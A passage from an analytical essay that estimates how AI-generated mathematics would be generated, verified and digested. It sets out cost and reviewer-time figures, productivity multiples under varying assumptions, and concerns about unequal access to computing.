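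In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. Litt stresses that this is not a prediction. The slowest-stage model alone can't explain a stall, because the last stage keeps working at its old speed as the queue grows. Progress would slow only if the queue also hindered people, for instance by making them spend their time sorting through it, or if fewer people wanted to do the last stage.

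### Applying the models to generation

By the earlier estimates for the October release, computing for all 4,000 problems cost between \$400,000 and \$4 million, or about \$550 to \$5,500 per manuscript, including the failures. A human paper, at \$90,000, costs 16 to 160 times as much. However, the \$90,000 also pays for checking and understanding. If generation is a third of the effort, \$30,000 is the fairer comparison, and the ratio drops to between 5 and 55.

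Matching a year of human papers by count would take about 186 such runs and cost \$74 million to \$740 million, compared with about \$12 billion for the human research. Computing is probably not the main obstacle, since large technology companies spend far more than this on data centers. But at the same yield, the runs would need about 740,000 open problems. Nobody has a list that long, so AI systems would have to pose most of the problems themselves, and people would then have to decide which answers were interesting.

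### Applying them to verification

In October, First Proof's 30 reviewers spent two days on at most 50 short solutions, or about 1.2 reviewer-days each. At this rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take at least about 870 reviewer-days, more than four working years for one person. The systems actually submitted 45 solutions, which raises the total to about 960.

This estimate is a rough lower bound, because First Proof's problems all had short human proofs, whereas one of OpenAI's manuscripts is 199 pages long. It could still be too high, mainly because some of the manuscripts come with a complete Lean proof, so a reviewer may need to check only the statement.

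Whether 870 days is a lot depends on who can do the work. If all 160,000 active mathematicians shared it, each would spend less than three minutes, but only a few of them could judge any given manuscript. FIZ Karlsruhe has a network of about 8,000 people who write reviews for zbMATH Open. The table shows how many days a year each person would spend if AI added another 134,000 papers.

| Who does the checking | 1.2 days per paper | 10 days per paper |
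|---|---|---|
| All 160,000 active mathematicians | 1 day | 8 days |
| 8,000 experienced reviewers | 20 days | 168 days |

The profession as a whole has enough hours to verify twice as many papers, but it is hard to get the work to people who are qualified and willing. Craven says that editors look for referees among people they know or who have published in the area, and that they will avoid anyone with a reputation for mass-producing AI papers, so the remaining experts get more requests. These experts have also mostly refereed because they want others to referee their own papers, and AI systems don't referee in return. Craven asks why AI output should go to journals at all, since a company gains more from a press release than from a publication.

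### What one could measure about digestion

Digestion has no standard unit, but researchers could collect several kinds of data:

- the number of results on which somebody has given a talk and answered experts' questions, which is Tao's test;
- the time until somebody else publishes a simpler proof, which was days for the Exponential Time Hypothesis;
- the number of later papers that use a step from the proof rather than only the statement;
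- how well a formal proof organizes its argument.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the last of these. An author can shorten a proof by proving a repeated argument once as a lemma and then referring to it. Logicians can measure how much lemmas shorten a proof by comparing it with its cut-free form, which uses no such lemmas. AI-written formal proofs achieved 31 percent of the available compression, compared with 73 percent for proofs in Mathlib. Among proofs that don't call any automation, the figures were 55 and 86 percent.

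Good lemmas often show that someone has recognized what the parts of an argument have in common, so compression is a reasonable clue to digestion. But Mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs, while much AI-written code has not been edited this way, so part of the gap may be due to editing rather than to who wrote the first version. A very compressed proof can also be hard to read, and developers could train models to score well on this measure without making the proofs clearer.

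### Which assumption matters most

An invented example combines the stages. Suppose 50 experts work full-time on AI results for a year, which gives them 10,000 working days. A company attempts 20,000 problems with a yield of 9 percent, or 1,800 correct results. The system also presents three wrong proofs for every two correct ones, and each proof takes 1.2 days to check, so the experts spend three days on checking per correct result. They spend ten more days digesting each result.

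At 13 days each, the experts finish about 770 results in the year. If they had written papers themselves at 120 days each, they would have finished 84, so AI multiplies their output by about nine. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Generated | Digested | Multiple of human output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,800 | 770 | 9 |
| Formal proofs for all, half a day to read each statement | 1,800 | 950 | 11 |
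| An AI grader halves the checking time | 1,800 | 870 | 10 |
| Computing costs a tenth as much | 18,000 | 770 | 9 |
| Yield falls to 1% as easier problems run out | 200 | 200 | 2.4 |
| Digestion takes 40 days | 1,800 | 230 | 2.8 |
| Digestion takes 2 days | 1,800 | 1,800 | 21 |
| Formal proofs, cheap computing and 2-day digestion | 18,000 | 4,000 | 48 |

The time for digestion affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. The 40-day case follows from Tao's equal stages, since a third of 120 days is 40, and it gives nearly the same threefold gain as Amdahl's law. The 10-day case assumes that people can absorb a finished proof much faster than mathematicians absorbed their own proofs while writing papers. The two-day case would require very good explanations, which AI systems don't yet reliably provide.

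Formal proofs and AI graders help only modestly here because checking takes just three of the 13 days. Formal proofs could reduce output in areas that need many new definitions. If reading the definitions took seven days per result, the experts would finish only about 590 results. Cheaper computing and more agents won't increase the number of finished results until people can process more of them. More agents would either finish the same work sooner or, with a larger budget, add to the queue.

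A falling yield is the biggest problem for these estimates. A model that has just solved 9 percent of a list of problems will probably do much worse on a second pass, because the easiest ones are gone. Better models and new questions arising from the solved problems could both raise the yield, but nobody knows whether they will outweigh the decline.

The choice of stage can matter more than any of these assumptions. With formal proofs and cheap computing, the experts could read the statements of all 18,000 results in a year if they didn't try to understand the proofs. That is about 214 times the human output. If they took ten days to digest each result, the same systems would multiply their output by 11.

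### Counting a famous theorem and a routine lemma

In all these multiples, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a minor lemma count as one result each. One alternative is to weight results by difficulty, and *AI and humanity's long conversation* suggests that the time a person needs for a task is a critical measure of its difficulty. For a collection of open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors guess how long the mathematician best able to solve each problem would need to work on it full-time for a 50 percent chance of success. Their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, so if results were weighted by time, one problem at the top would count as much as 39 to 520 at the bottom.

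With such weights, a few results dominate the total. If ten of OpenAI's 372 families would each have taken a person five years and the other 362 a month each, the total would be about 80 years. The ten would account for 50 of those years, so the estimate would depend mostly on ten guesses. Including a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would make the estimate even less reliable, because nobody can sensibly say how long a person would have needed to solve it.

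Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the collection also sorts its problems into tiers of significance, as judged by mathematicians, because difficult problems aren't always important. A fair comparison would have to weight the 134,000 human papers in the same way, and many would presumably get a low weight. AI's share of the weighted total would then be much larger than its share of the papers, although no one has rated enough papers to say how much larger.

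### Who has the computing

An average productivity multiple can hide large differences between people. If AI makes 1 percent of mathematicians ten times as productive and the rest 1.2 times, the average is only 1.3. The arXiv data suggest some concentration of this kind, since the number of authors with at least ten submissions in eight months rose 170 percent.

First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, quotes AGMAI's concern about a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Etingof and Gerovitch expect high costs and restricted access to delay the effect on mathematicians. Runge proposes a public system that would give every user the same token budget.

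Giving all 160,000 active mathematicians equal access to commercial products through a \$200-a-month subscription would cost only about \$380 million a year, or 3 percent of the \$12 billion estimated for their research. But the October results came from an internal model that no subscription included at the time, so a multiple based on them applies to OpenAI rather than to most mathematicians.
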